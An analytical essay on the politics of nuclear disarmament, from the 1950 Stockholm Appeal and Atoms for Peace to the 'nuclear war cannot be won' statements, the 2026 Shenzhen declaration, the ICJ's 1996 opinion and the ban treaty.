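In July 2025, Nobel laureates and nuclear experts met in Chicago, with Pugwash as one of the organizers. They asked for a global moratorium on nuclear tests and a new arms control framework that would include the United States, Russia and China, according to the Atomic Photographers Guild (2025). They accepted that fear of nuclear war had helped preserve some stability, but called permanent dependence on fear "a reckless gamble", UChicago News reported. Karen Hallberg, secretary general of Pugwash, told Physics Today that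 the requests were "urgent and realistic", but that only eliminating all nuclear weapons could prevent a catastrophe.

The moratorium would mostly require governments to keep refraining from nuclear tests, since only North Korea has openly conducted one after 1998. A new arms control framework would require much more of them. New START lapsed seven months later.

Pugwash held its own conference in Hiroshima that November, with about 190 participants from some 40 countries and regions, according to The Japan Times (2025). In Pugwash's *Hiroshima Declaration 2025* (2025), its council criticized explicit nuclear threats and recent attacks on nuclear facilities. The council also said that nobody should use nuclear weapons again "under any circumstances", because a nuclear war would destroy "not only nations but the future of humankind itself", as quoted in Jiji Press' *Scientists Call for Abolition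 of N-Weapons* (2025). This went much further than the Chicago requests. A government that followed this rule could not use nuclear weapons even to retaliate for a nuclear attack, so it would have given up nuclear deterrence.

The Vatican hosted another assembly of laureates near Rome in July 2026. They called for rapid action to eliminate all nuclear weapons, according to IPPNW's *Global Nobel Laureates Call for the Abolition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), and warned about using artificial intelligence in nuclear command systems. They also wanted people to keep meaningful control over decisions about war, according to CADE's *Nobel laureates sign Rome Declaration on nuclear weapons and AI*. The American and Chinese presidents had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither country has set a date for giving up its arsenal.

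## When was talk of human survival used as Cold War propaganda?

In 1950, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who later worked with Russell on the 1955 manifesto, led a petition against the atomic bomb that suited the Soviet bloc far better than the West. The Soviet and American governments both ran publicity campaigns about the atom and the future of humanity, and each shaped its message to protect its own weapons plans. Soviet leaders also disciplined their own prime minister for describing the danger too plainly. Much of what the propagandists told the public was true, but governments on both sides used the similarity between propaganda and independent campaigners' warnings to discredit the campaigners.

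### The Stockholm Appeal

The World Peace Council, with Joliot-Curie as its president, grew out of a movement that the Soviet Union began sponsoring in 1949. In Stockholm in March 1950, the movement's leaders called for an absolute ban on atomic weapons under strict international control and said that any government that used the bomb first would be committing a crime against humanity. Marx Memorial Library's *The Threat of Nuclear War and the Stockholm Appeal* gives a total of 273,470,566 signatures for the appeal, reportedly including those of every adult in the Soviet Union. *Warsaw event of the communists of the world*, from Poland's Institute of National Remembrance, a state body that studies Nazi and communist crimes, cites an encyclopedia's figure of about 500 million. Late returns from China may explain part of the difference.

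Nobody independent could check either figure. By the official count, about 115 million of the signatures were Soviet, or two-fifths of the lower total. A petition signed by every adult in a dictatorship shows how well the state can collect signatures but very little about what people think. Many people in Western countries signed freely, and some suffered for it. The American government prosecuted W. E. B. Du Bois, the Black scholar who chaired a center that promoted the appeal, for failing to register as a foreign agent. A judge acquitted him in 1951.

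The appeal came when the Soviet Union was far behind in nuclear weapons. The United States had 299 in 1950, according to the US Department of Energy (DOE), while CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009* estimates that the Soviet Union had five. A ban would have taken away the main American answer to the larger Soviet army while barely weakening the Soviet Union. The signers also condemned the first use of atomic weapons but not starting a war with conventional ones. In mid-May 1950, six weeks before North Korea invaded the South, organizers were already claiming 3 million signatures in the North, according to the CIA's digest of the Chinese press, *Partisans of Peace Movement Claim 10 Million Signatures in China*.

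The petition form of the American Campaign Committee for the World Peace Appeal quoted the UN secretary-general, Trygve Lie, blessing everyone "who works for peace". That summer, Lie supported the UN's defense of South Korea. Forster's *Bellicose peace* describes how the World Peace Council, by contrast, praised China in 1954 as a "fortress" of world peace because of actions such as fighting in Korea.

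### Operation Candor and "Atoms for Peace"

The American campaign began with a genuine warning. In January 1953, a panel under J. Robert Oppenheimer told the government that the Soviet Union would one day have enough bombs to destroy American civilization, however many the United States had, and urged officials to be candid about this. Chernus's *Candor And Korea* traces how Eisenhower's advisers turned that advice into Operation Candor, a publicity campaign meant to prepare Americans for a long cold war. The advisers worried that the public would refuse to pay for it if they felt too little fear and would panic if they felt too much. They had no serious disarmament proposal in mind. In March 1953, Eisenhower and Dulles agreed that they had to break down the taboos around using atomic weapons.

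By July, the plan was for six 15-minute broadcasts about an "Age of Peril", with the head of the FBI among the speakers (Eisenhower Foundation, *Operation Candor Plan to Educate Americans About the Soviet Threat*, 1953). In the last one, the president would encourage Americans to support civil defense, buy savings bonds and donate blood. In August, the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device, and Eisenhower suggested that countries pool some of their nuclear material for peaceful uses. Jackson (1955), the adviser who ran Candor, later credited Eisenhower personally with the idea.

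Eisenhower presented the pool of nuclear material to the United Nations on December 8, 1953, in his *Atoms for Peace* speech. He warned of "the probability of civilization destroyed" and proposed an international agency that would use the material for medicine, farming and electricity. He also told the delegates that the American stockpile "increases daily". The table combines the Department of Energy's American figures with CNDP India's Soviet ones.

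| Year | American weapons | Their total yield (megatons) | Soviet weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 299 | 10 | 5 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 73 | 120 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 2,880 | 200 |
| 1957 | 5,543 | 17,546 | 660 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 20,491 | 1,605 |

In the seven years after the speech, the number of American weapons grew sixteenfold and their combined explosive power about 280-fold. In 1954, the government set aside 100 kilograms of nuclear material for the proposed agency, enough for a few bombs at most, and built 535 weapons.

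Officials spoke frankly among themselves about the speech's publicity value. The Operations Coordinating Board's *Progress Report on Nuclear Energy Projects and Related Information Programs* (1954) describes how the group coordinating such campaigns worked under a plan to "exploit" the president's proposals. Voice of America, the government's foreign radio service, gave peaceful uses of atomic energy more attention than any other subject, partly to offset protests against American bomb tests. As evidence of success, the board cited *The Economist*, which had called the proposal "genuine psychological warfare". It also worried that releasing too much about fallout could harm "international security interests". The Atomic Energy Commission did not publish a full account of fallout until February 1955, almost a year after an American test had poisoned the Japanese fishing crew. On this subject,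 communist speakers who warned of the danger were closer to the truth than American officials, who kept silent about it.

The speech also had a serious purpose. Eisenhower told his National Security Council that it was "a matter of despair" to look ahead to nothing but more bombs, and the agency he proposed opened in 1957 and still inspects civilian nuclear programs. But Chernus, in *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace*, calls the president's broader aim "apocalypse management", and the phrase fits because Eisenhower offered the world a share in the benefits of the atom without asking anyone to stop making bombs. The Soviet government's reply suited its own side just as well. It asked for a promise never to use nuclear weapons, which would again have been a greater sacrifice for the Americans.

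### Malenkov and the end of civilization

On March 12, 1954, the Soviet prime minister, Georgy Malenkov, told a meeting of voters that a new world war would mean the end of world civilization. TIME's *The Cold War* pointed out that Soviet leaders had told their citizens for years that such a war would destroy only capitalism. Malenkov soon retreated. He told one chamber of the Supreme Soviet, the country's parliament, that any aggressor "would be crushed", and Khrushchev, the party leader, told the other that a war would end in the collapse of capitalism, TIME reported.

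At a meeting of the party's Central Committee in January 1955, his rival Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, called the remark a dangerous theoretical error, according to the Wilson Center's *Central Committee Plenum of the CPSU Ninth Session, Morning* (1955). Molotov also complained that Joliot-Curie had written "gibberish" about the destruction of humankind. Party leaders had wondered whether to publish it, he said, and did so only to spare Joliot-Curie embarrassment. So the man who led Moscow's worldwide campaign against the bomb was making a claim that Soviet leaders considered false, or at least thought should not be said.

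In February, according to the Wilson Center's *Transcript of a Meeting of the Party group* (1955), Khrushchev said war would lead "not to the end of civilization but to the end of capitalism", and objected that talk of the end of civilization would "demobilize" people. The Central Committee had already concluded that such talk helped enemies who relied on "atomic blackmail". Malenkov accepted the criticism point by point, lost his post as prime minister and became minister of power stations.

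The worry about blackmail follows from the arithmetic of brinkmanship. Leaders who expect to lose 1,000 units of value in a war should give up something worth 10 once the risk of war passes 1%. If they announce that war would end everything, and an opponent takes this to mean a loss of 10,000, the opponent may think a risk just above 0.1% is enough to make them concede. Leaders who tell the truth about the danger may therefore seem easier to blackmail.

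But the remark was only one of many charges against Malenkov. His rivals also attacked his friendship with Beria, his views on Germany and his policies on farming and consumer goods, and they might have removed him even without it. They also had reason to think he was right. In the spring of 1954, Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet bomb project, and several colleagues drafted an article warning that about a hundred large hydrogen bombs could make life impossible everywhere on Earth. The draft, which David Holloway describes in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), went to the leadership but was never published. The figure was much too pessimistic, but the scientists wrote the draft for their own government, so it is better evidence of what they feared than any petition.

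### Half of humanity

Mao Zedong took the opposite position from Malenkov and kept to it. In 1946, he called the atomic bomb a paper tiger. Vuori's *Chinese Macrosecuritization* recounts that in 1954 Mao told India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, that the socialist countries would survive a nuclear war and the imperialists would not. At a conference of communist parties in Moscow in 1957, Mao said that at worst half of humanity would die, but the other half would remain and the whole world would become socialist. Khrushchev thought this naive and dangerous. Smaller communist parties objected that some Chinese might survive but their own countries would not.

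Mao had a practical reason to play down the bomb. China had no nuclear weapons until 1964 and could do little against an American attack, so fear might have weakened both its army and its bargaining position. As early as 1945, he had reprimanded a party newspaper for dwelling on the bomb's power. Vuori writes that by the 1960s, the Chinese authorities treated it as reactionary to warn that a nuclear war would destroy the world.

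Mao's statement was more defensible than its reputation suggests if it is taken only as a prediction about extinction. Even in the worst modern famine estimate, more than a billion people survive. But he had no basis for believing that the survivors would build a flourishing socialist world, and he showed little concern for the half who would die.

The Soviet and Chinese parties argued about this openly in 1963, while Moscow was negotiating the test ban with Washington and London. In an open letter that July, the Soviet party wrote that an atomic bomb would kill workers along with capitalists. Chinese writers accused Khrushchev of "nuclear fetishism" and of using fear of war to excuse surrender. They saw the test ban as an attempt to keep China from getting a bomb. Eight years after condemning Malenkov, Soviet leaders were using an argument much like his to defend a treaty they wanted and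 to claim leadership of the communist world.

### The neutron bomb

A neutron bomb is a small hydrogen bomb that releases more of its energy as radiation and less as blast and heat. American planners wanted it to kill Soviet tank crews in West Germany with less damage to nearby towns. After *The Washington Post* reported on the program in June 1977, Soviet media called it the ideal capitalist weapon, because it killed people and spared property. The World Peace Council organized protests, and Brezhnev wrote to Western leaders. The CIA later estimated that a campaign on this scale would cost more than $100 million.

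In April 1978, President Carter postponed production of the neutron bomb. The Soviet campaign against it probably contributed, but many Western Europeans had objections of their own. Egon Bahr, a leading West German Social Democrat, had called the weapon a perversion of thought. West Germany's government would accept it only if another country on the continent did too, and Carter himself disliked it.

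The best argument against the neutron bomb was that a weapon that seemed less destructive would be easier to use, and that using it could start an all-out nuclear war. Supporters replied that a believable defense against tanks would make any war less likely. Who paid for the posters had no bearing on whether either argument was right. But Soviet speakers said little about the SS-20 missiles that the Soviet Union was then deploying within range of Western Europe. Each missile carried three warheads, and each warhead was about ten times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. In November 1978, Brezhnev told visiting American senators that the Soviet Union had tested a neutron weapon too.

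### Did Soviet intelligence invent nuclear winter?

Sergei Tretyakov, a Russian intelligence officer who defected in 2000, made the most serious charge of this kind. He said in Pete Earley's *Comrade J* (2008) that the KGB had spread false research on nuclear winter to turn Western Europeans against new American missiles, partly by getting it to *Ambio*, a Swedish scientific journal.

Tretyakov was repeating what others had told him, and no supporting document has appeared. The published science clearly began outside the Soviet Union. Paul Crutzen, a Dutch chemist working in West Germany, and John Birks, an American, calculated the effects of smoke from burning forests and oil for *Ambio* in 1982. Turco, Sagan and their colleagues built on that work and on studies of volcanoes and Martian dust storms. Soviet modelers then used an American climate model. In 1985, the analyst Leon Gouré complained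 in a study for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency that Soviet scientists had mostly borrowed American data and methods. His complaint is hard to reconcile with the idea that Moscow invented the theory.

That Soviet officials promoted nuclear winter is not in doubt. They cited it against American missiles and Reagan's defense program while their own arsenal went on growing. We can ask how much this should affect anyone's belief in the theory:

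odds after hearing the claim = odds before × (chance they would say it if true) / (chance they would say it if false).

If Soviet officials were 90% likely to promote the theory of nuclear winter whether it was true or false, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so their support does not change the odds that the theory is true. Researchers still have to settle the dispute over soot by studying fires and smoke.

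### Criticizing both blocs

European Nuclear Disarmament (END) tried to campaign for human survival without serving the interests of either side. E. P. Thompson, who wrote about "exterminism", launched its appeal with other campaigners in April 1980. They wanted to remove nuclear weapons from all of Europe, "from Poland to Portugal", and wrote that guilt for the arms race "lies squarely upon both parties". They also defended the right of people in the East to protest.

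Western governments often treated such campaigners as Moscow's helpers. In 1982, President Reagan said that foreign agents had helped stir up the American movement for a freeze on nuclear weapons. The FBI found that Soviet agents had tried to influence that movement but did not control it. In the East, Yuri Zhukov, head of the official Soviet Peace Committee, wrote to Western activists in December 1982, accusing END's organizers of trying to split the peace movement. In the summer of that year, a group of Muscovites had begun calling for trust between ordinary Soviet and American citizens. The authorities put one of its founders, the artist Sergei Batovrin, in a psychiatric hospital. East German officials punished young people for wearing a badge that read "swords into ploughshares", although the badge showed a statue that the Soviet Union had given to the United Nations.

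Decades of official campaigns also made Eastern dissidents wary of Western peace campaigners. In "Anatomy of a Reticence" (1985), the Czech playwright Václav Havel wrote that his government had put "peace" on so many banners that people no longer took the word seriously. He thought missiles were a symptom of the conflict, and that a state that did not respect its own citizens could not be trusted to keep the peace abroad. Many Western campaigners thought removing the missiles could not wait for political reform. END wanted to work with both the dissidents and the official committees, but when it invited both to its 1984 convention in Perugia, Eastern governments let the officials travel and kept most of the dissidents at home.

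## What have leaders meant by saying that nuclear war cannot be won?

Malenkov's rivals attacked him in 1955 for saying that a world war would end civilization. In 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan had first said this in 1982, and Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin repeated it in November 2026. Leaders have used the statement both to argue for abolishing nuclear weapons and to justify keeping them. It has mattered most when they attached specific promises to it.

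### An answer to the freeze movement

By the spring of 1982, a large American movement was calling for a freeze on nuclear weapons. In a radio address on April 17, Reagan said that nuclear war cannot be won and told people who protested against it, "I'm with you". But he spent much of the address disagreeing with them (Reagan Library, 1982). He credited 37 years without a world war to a balance of power, which he thought the United States had let weaken in the 1970s, and he rejected a freeze because he believed it would preserve a Soviet lead. He wanted both sides to cut their arsenals, but he expected no Soviet concessions until the United States built up its own forces. He cited the American offer of international control in 1946 as proof of good faith.

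Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* describes a dramatic change in the administration's rhetoric while it was campaigning against the antinuclear movement at home and in Western Europe. Its military planning changed much less. In late May, *The New York Times* reported that secret Pentagon guidance required American forces to be able to "prevail" even in a long nuclear war. Still, an American diplomat recalled in an oral history for ADST, an archive of diplomats' memories, that Reagan believed what he said. His advisers may nevertheless have liked the line for its publicity value.

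In his State of the Union address in January 1984, two months after Soviet negotiators had walked out of talks on missiles in Europe, Reagan repeated that nuclear war cannot be won. Speaking directly to the Soviet people, he said that the only value in having nuclear weapons was to make sure nobody used them. He then asked, "would it not be better to do away with them entirely?" (Project Gutenberg, *State of the Union Addresses*). Nine days earlier, he had described his goal in a speech as "deterrence, plain and simple" (draft at the Reagan Library).

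### An all-night negotiation in Geneva

Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985 and met Reagan in Geneva that November. The Americans had objected to drafting a joint statement in advance, so two officials, Rozanne Ridgway and Aleksandr Bessmertnykh, negotiated one overnight. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, they finished at about six in the morning.

Gorbachev had hoped to stop Reagan's missile defense program and failed. According to the National Security Archive (2005), the most important thing he obtained instead was the sentence saying that nuclear war cannot be won, although Reagan had been saying this for three years. Back in Moscow, Gorbachev emphasized the sentence and played down the dispute over space weapons.

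The two leaders also agreed on the importance of preventing "any war between them, whether nuclear or conventional", and said they would not seek military superiority. They called for early progress on halving their nuclear arms and on an interim agreement about intermediate-range missiles (Reagan Library, 1985).

The Russian wording was slightly different. In a translation held by DTIC, the Pentagon's technical archive, the Soviet parliament welcomed the agreement that nuclear war "must never be unleashed" and could have no winners. Because a country that retaliates is fighting a nuclear war it did not unleash, the Russian version was closer to a promise not to strike first, which the Soviet government had already made in 1982. Russia kept this wording in its versions of the 2021 and 2022 statements, long after it had dropped the no-first-strike promise.

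### What came of it at Reykjavik

In January 1986, Gorbachev proposed eliminating all nuclear weapons by 2000. When talks stalled, he suggested a quick meeting with Reagan. His adviser Anatoly Chernyaev wanted him to stun Reagan by opening with a proposal to cut strategic weapons by 50%, according to a Hoover Press history.

At Reykjavik in October, both sides went well beyond that. The Americans proposed to halve strategic weapons in five years and eliminate all ballistic missiles in ten, while Gorbachev wanted every strategic weapon gone in ten. Reagan said he would be happy to eliminate all nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev said they could do it. Then the talks broke down over missile defense.

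A deal might have run into trouble anyway. British prime minister Margaret Thatcher flew to Camp David in November and got Reagan to confirm that NATO would go on relying on nuclear deterrence. She did not want a nuclear war either, but she thought the weapons kept the Soviet army out of Western Europe.

At Reykjavik, the two sides also outlined an agreement on intermediate-range missiles that would allow none in Europe and 100 warheads for each side elsewhere. The two governments later lowered the limit of 100 to zero, signed the INF Treaty in December 1987 and destroyed 2,692 missiles. Gennady Gerasimov, a Soviet spokesman, told WGBH that year that people had first seen Reykjavik as a failure, but that both sides soon decided "this was where it all started".

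The sentence alone probably did little to bring this about, since Reagan had said the same thing in 1982 and 1984 without getting a treaty. The larger change was that a Soviet leader now wanted deep cuts, partly because the arms race cost so much. Saying it jointly did remove the danger of blackmail that worried Malenkov's critics, because neither side gains an advantage when both admit war would be ruinous. In the earlier example, if both governments come to expect ten times the loss, A can still get its province back with only a tenth of the risk.

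### Why can a government say this and still threaten first use?

"Cannot be won" is a claim about what a nuclear war would do. Abolitionists conclude from it that nuclear weapons are dangerous and useless, and that governments should get rid of them. Supporters of deterrence think the certainty of ruin makes the weapons useful. Reagan (1982), in *Radio Address to the Nation on Production of the MX Missile*, argued that American forces kept the peace because any attacker knew an attack would bring it "disaster, not victory".

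In the simple model of deterrence, the statement that nobody can win a nuclear war means that L, the loss, is enormous, but it doesn't specify p, the chance of retaliation. A can therefore agree with B that a nuclear war would ruin them both and still threaten to start one if B's army crosses the border. The threat works because the war would be a disaster for both and B cannot be sure that A would hold back. The United States used this kind of threat to protect Western Europe, and both the United States and Russia still allow for using nuclear weapons first.

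"Must never be fought" is harder to reconcile with such a threat. If A promised never to fight a nuclear war, whatever happened, and B believed it, p would be zero and A's weapons would deter nobody. A government that relies on deterrence must therefore treat the phrase as a goal, not a promise. Its leaders can be sincere about the goal because, as Schelling pointed out, a threat can depend on the chance that they will lose control. But they also need their opponent to doubt that they would keep to it in every case.

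### Fifty-two days

Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed in Geneva in June 2021 that nuclear war cannot be won, as the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, notes. Russian diplomats had asked the first Trump administration to do the same, without success. Biden and Putin also announced a dialogue on strategic stability to prepare for future arms control. The two sides met three times before Washington broke off the talks over the invasion of Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

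On January 3, 2022, the leaders of the five nuclear-weapon states issued a fuller statement, which Russia said it had initiated. They had prepared it for an NPT conference that was due to open the next day until the pandemic delayed it. The leaders adopted both readings of the sentence. They wrote that nuclear weapons, for as long as they exist, "should serve defensive purposes, deter aggression, and prevent war", and they also named a world without nuclear weapons as the ultimate goal.

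Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later (Croucher, 2026, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*). That morning, Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences unlike any in their history, and three days later he put his nuclear forces on special alert. In August, he told the delayed NPT conference that nobody could win a nuclear war. Seven weeks later, he said that Russia would use all available means to defend its territory and that this was not a bluff. He was about to annex four Ukrainian provinces, so the threat seemed to cover land that Ukraine was trying to retake.

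Putin's threats were consistent with the claim that nuclear war cannot be won. They even depended on it, because they frightened Western governments only insofar as those governments expected a nuclear war to be a disaster. The threats are much harder to reconcile with the promise that nuclear weapons would serve defensive purposes and deter aggression, because Putin was using the threats to stop other countries from helping the country Russia had invaded. His government answered that Russia was defending itself against NATO.

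The threats had some success. NATO kept its troops out of the war, and its members held back some weapons for months. But they continued to arm Ukraine. In November 2022 Ukrainian troops retook the city of Kherson, which Putin had declared part of Russia six weeks earlier, and he did not use nuclear weapons.

### Do plans for limited strikes contradict it?

If a president ordered a small nuclear strike and the enemy then gave up, the United States would have won a nuclear war. It did something like this in 1945 against Japan, which could not retaliate in kind. So the statement that nuclear war cannot be won makes most sense as a claim about two sides that can each destroy the other. Supporters of limited nuclear options, such as those Elbridge Colby described in August 2026, can accept it in that sense and add that a limited strike would be meant to stop a war before it became unwinnable.

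But that argument requires confidence that the war would stay small. In the earlier example of a strike to save an ally's territory, the chance of escalation had to be below 2.5%. Anyone who thinks that nuclear war between such opponents cannot be won presumably believes that the chance is higher, or that no president could know it was lower. In either case, ordering the strike would be reckless.

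A government could still buy the weapons to make an enemy less sure of what would happen, without intending to use them. That is consistent with saying that nuclear war cannot be won, though a later president with other intentions would also have the weapons. But a plan to "prevail" in a large nuclear war contradicts the statement. When critics attacked the Pentagon's 1982 guidance, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger replied that a defense secretary who did not plan to prevail would deserve impeachment.

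### The declaration at Shenzhen

By May 2026, Trump was already seeking a deal with Russia and China to cap all three countries' warheads, the Associated Press reported in *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026). He also seems to have insisted on putting nuclear weapons on the agenda when he met Xi and Putin in Shenzhen on November 19, according to the Arms Control Association.

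The declaration has four points. The first three concern United Nations reform, fuel supplies and limits on the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the presidents reaffirmed the sentence and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and preventing proliferation, according to the text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). They set no date and mentioned no cuts. They also left out the goal of a world without nuclear weapons, which all three governments had endorsed in 2022, and the Geneva pledges to prevent conventional war and not to seek superiority. Putin told reporters that the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

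Separately, Trump told Fox News that China had offered to stop its buildup if the United States got rid of 2,000 weapons. That would leave about 1,700 in the usable American stockpile, still nearly three times as many as China has. He called this "a hard thing" to do, but he also said, "You only need about ten." A country needs more than ten to be sure that ten would survive an attack, but if a handful is enough to deter, much of the American arsenal of 3,700 must serve some other purpose, such as attacking an enemy's missiles.

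Xi compared nuclear weapons to a sword of Damocles hanging over humanity and said that governments should eventually destroy them all. China has called for their elimination for decades, but the Arms Control Association noticed that Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins any talks. The omission could mean that China is slightly more willing to join talks, or he may have left the condition out because the speech was short.

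Just before the summit, NTI's *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026) suggested that a commitment to dialogue, with clear directives to begin it, would be a significant result. The presidents made the commitment but published no directives. On November 25, Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said only that the three foreign ministries would keep working on the summit's topics and might return to nuclear risks, according to Life.ru's *Ушаков* (2026).

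Williams (2026), in *Trilateral “Denuclearization”*, treated the talks partly as another contest, advising the United States to use them to prepare for arms control but also to "out-compete" Russia and China in nuclear diplomacy.

### Is it an empty ritual?

Croucher thinks the Shenzhen declaration is worthless, and the events of 2022 are good evidence for his view. A government planning an invasion can sign it as easily as a peaceful government can, so one can infer very little from a signature about what either will do.

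The Council for a Livable World's *Reagan on Nuclear War*, by contrast, argues that the impossibility of winning should "dictate all policy choices" about American nuclear weapons. But this principle is too general to do that. Reagan could use it to support both a buildup and abolition, and a government cannot work out from it whether to keep 3,700 weapons, ten or none.

Yet governments have acted as if the words matter. American officials resisted repeating them for several years. In November 2022, when other countries were accusing Russia of nuclear blackmail, the Russian government publicly reaffirmed the January statement. Two weeks later, the G20 countries, including Russia, declared that the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons was "inadmissible". Fear of a NATO response and warnings from China and India may explain Putin's restraint better than any of these statements. But he had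 to deny making the nuclear threats he appeared to be making, which suggests that they hurt Russia diplomatically.

The promises made alongside the sentence are a better test of what leaders meant.

| Statement | Promise that outsiders could check | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reagan and Gorbachev, 1985 | Speed up talks on strategic and intermediate-range weapons | INF Treaty in 1987, START in 1991 |
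| Biden and Putin, 2021 | Begin a dialogue on strategic stability | Three meetings, then the United States broke it off |
| Five nuclear-weapon states, 2022 | Preserve and comply with arms control agreements | Russia suspended its part in New START in 2023 |
| Trump, Xi and Putin, 2026 | Hold a dialogue on nuclear risks | No date by early December |

Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, called the Shenzhen text "useful but woefully insufficient". He wants all five countries to promise to freeze the size of their nuclear forces and to add no warheads to the missiles and bombers they already have. A government could clearly break these promises without fighting a nuclear war, which is almost the only way to break the statement that such a war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Satellites could check much of the first promise, but counting the warheads inside a missile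 would require inspectors.

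## Can a humanitarian ban displace deterrence?

In July 2017, 122 countries voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which bans nuclear weapons and any threat to use them. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, nor has any NATO member, Japan, South Korea or Australia. The ban has given countries outside these alliances a strong argument that deterrence endangers them, but there is much less evidence that it has changed what nuclear-armed governments do.

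### Seven votes to seven

In December 1994, the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons "in any circumstance". The question came from the World Court Project, a campaign by lawyers, doctors and peace groups, according to IPPNW's *Advisory Opinion of the International Court of Justice on Nuclear Weapons* (2026).

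In *Menace ou emploi d'armes nucléaires* (July 1996), the International Court of Justice wrote that nuclear weapons could destroy "all civilization and the entire ecosystem of the planet", but also that it could not lose sight of "the fundamental right of every State to survival". The judges concluded that using nuclear weapons would generally break the laws of war, but that they could not say whether it would be lawful when a state's survival was at stake. The opinion thus left unresolved the conflict between the rival survival claims that Lewis-Jones describes.

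The judges split seven to seven on this conclusion, and President Mohammed Bedjaoui's casting vote carried it. The United Nations' case summary, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), shows that the seven opponents disagreed with one another. Three thought that international law already banned nuclear weapons completely, so at least ten of the 14 judges considered nuclear use generally or always unlawful.

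Judge Gilbert Guillaume argued that if the law does not address what a state may do as a last resort, the state is free to act, so the Court had implicitly accepted deterrence. Bedjaoui denied this, and thought it would be very rash to put a state's survival above humanity's. The case the Court left open was the most important one, since, as Mohamed Shahabuddeen pointed out in the *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen* (1996), if nuclear use could ever be lawful, it would be when a state's survival was at stake.

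Guillaume's argument has a gap, because "every State" includes states outside the war. The Pacific island country of Nauru told the judges that a weapon used elsewhere could violate a neutral country's rights by damaging its territory. The judges agreed that the law of neutrality applied to nuclear weapons but did not work out the consequences.

Kavka thought it could be right to intend an act that would be wrong to carry out, but the Court held that threatening to use force is illegal if using it would be. No government argued otherwise. The legality of deterrence therefore depends on whether nuclear weapons could legally be used in the kind of emergency on which the judges did not rule, and a government could hardly claim such an emergency over a single province.

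The Court also explained why no general ban had developed through custom, the unwritten law that grows out of what states do and accept as binding. Most of the General Assembly wanted a ban, but too many states still held to deterrence. Supporters of a ban would have to write a treaty and also weaken the belief that deterrence was legitimate.

### Who would treat the burned?

The 2010 NPT review conference created an opening for a humanitarian ban when all the parties, including the five nuclear-weapon states, expressed "deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons". Norway, Mexico and Austria then held conferences on those consequences.

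| Conference | Date | States attending |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo | March 2013 | 127 |
| Nayarit, Mexico | February 2014 | 146 |
| Vienna | December 2014 | 158 |

The delegates in Oslo asked what would happen if a nuclear threat failed, whereas strategists usually ask whether it will work. The delegates concluded that no state or international body could deal adequately with the immediate emergency after even one nuclear explosion. Their question also changed who could speak with authority, because a Mexican health official, for example, can know how many burn beds a hospital has without seeing American war plans.

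The five nuclear-weapon states stayed away from the Oslo and Nayarit conferences, but the United States and Britain attended the one in Vienna. There, Austria promised to help "fill the legal gap for the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons". This promise became the Humanitarian Pledge, which 127 states eventually endorsed. In December 2016, the General Assembly agreed to hold negotiations, and delegates completed the treaty in only about four weeks of talks between March and July 2017, according to UNODA's *Treaty overview*. The Netherlands cast the only vote against the treaty, and Singapore abstained.

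The organizers' model was the bans on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, which other governments negotiated without waiting for the largest military powers. But most armies could do without landmines, and even the landmine ban has weakened since Russia invaded Ukraine. Five NATO members that border Russia have left it.

### "Never under any circumstances"

Countries that join the United Nations' *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017) promise in Article 1 "never under any circumstances" to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, among other things. For those countries, this removes the exception the International Court of Justice left open in 1996.

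| What a party may not do | What this rules out |
|---|---|
| Develop, test, make, own or stockpile nuclear weapons | Any national arsenal |
| Use them or threaten to use them | Deterrence, including a threat to retaliate |
| Allow them on its territory | Hosting American bombs, as several NATO members do |
| Assist, encourage or induce anyone to do these things | Probably, asking an ally for nuclear protection |

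The parties also have to help victims of nuclear use and testing under their jurisdiction, and clean up contaminated land.

A nuclear-armed state can join the ban treaty in two ways. It can destroy its weapons first and then let an international authority verify that they are gone. Or it can join while it still has them, in which case it must take them out of operation immediately, submit a plan within 60 days for eliminating them, and negotiate that plan with the authority. At their first meeting, in 2022, the parties gave such states ten years to destroy their weapons, with a possible extension. A country that hosts another state's weapons has 90 days to get them removed.

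Neither route into the treaty depends on what rivals do. If the United States joined alone, it would have to stand down its weapons at once while Russia and China kept theirs. Several governments could agree to join on the same day, but they would have to negotiate that separately. The treaty therefore leaves open the hardest question of the 1946 negotiations, which was who should take the first risk.

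### A danger to countries that threaten nobody

Evidence about burns and famine cannot settle the argument over deterrence, because defenders of deterrence rely on the same fear of catastrophe. In 2023, the TPNW's parties asked Austria to lead consultations on their own security concerns. Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian diplomat who led the work, consulted governments, scientists, the Red Cross and campaigners. *Security Risks Emanating from Nuclear Weapons* (Kmentt, 2025) lists challenging the "nuclear deterrence paradigm" with scientific evidence among the aims of the consultations.

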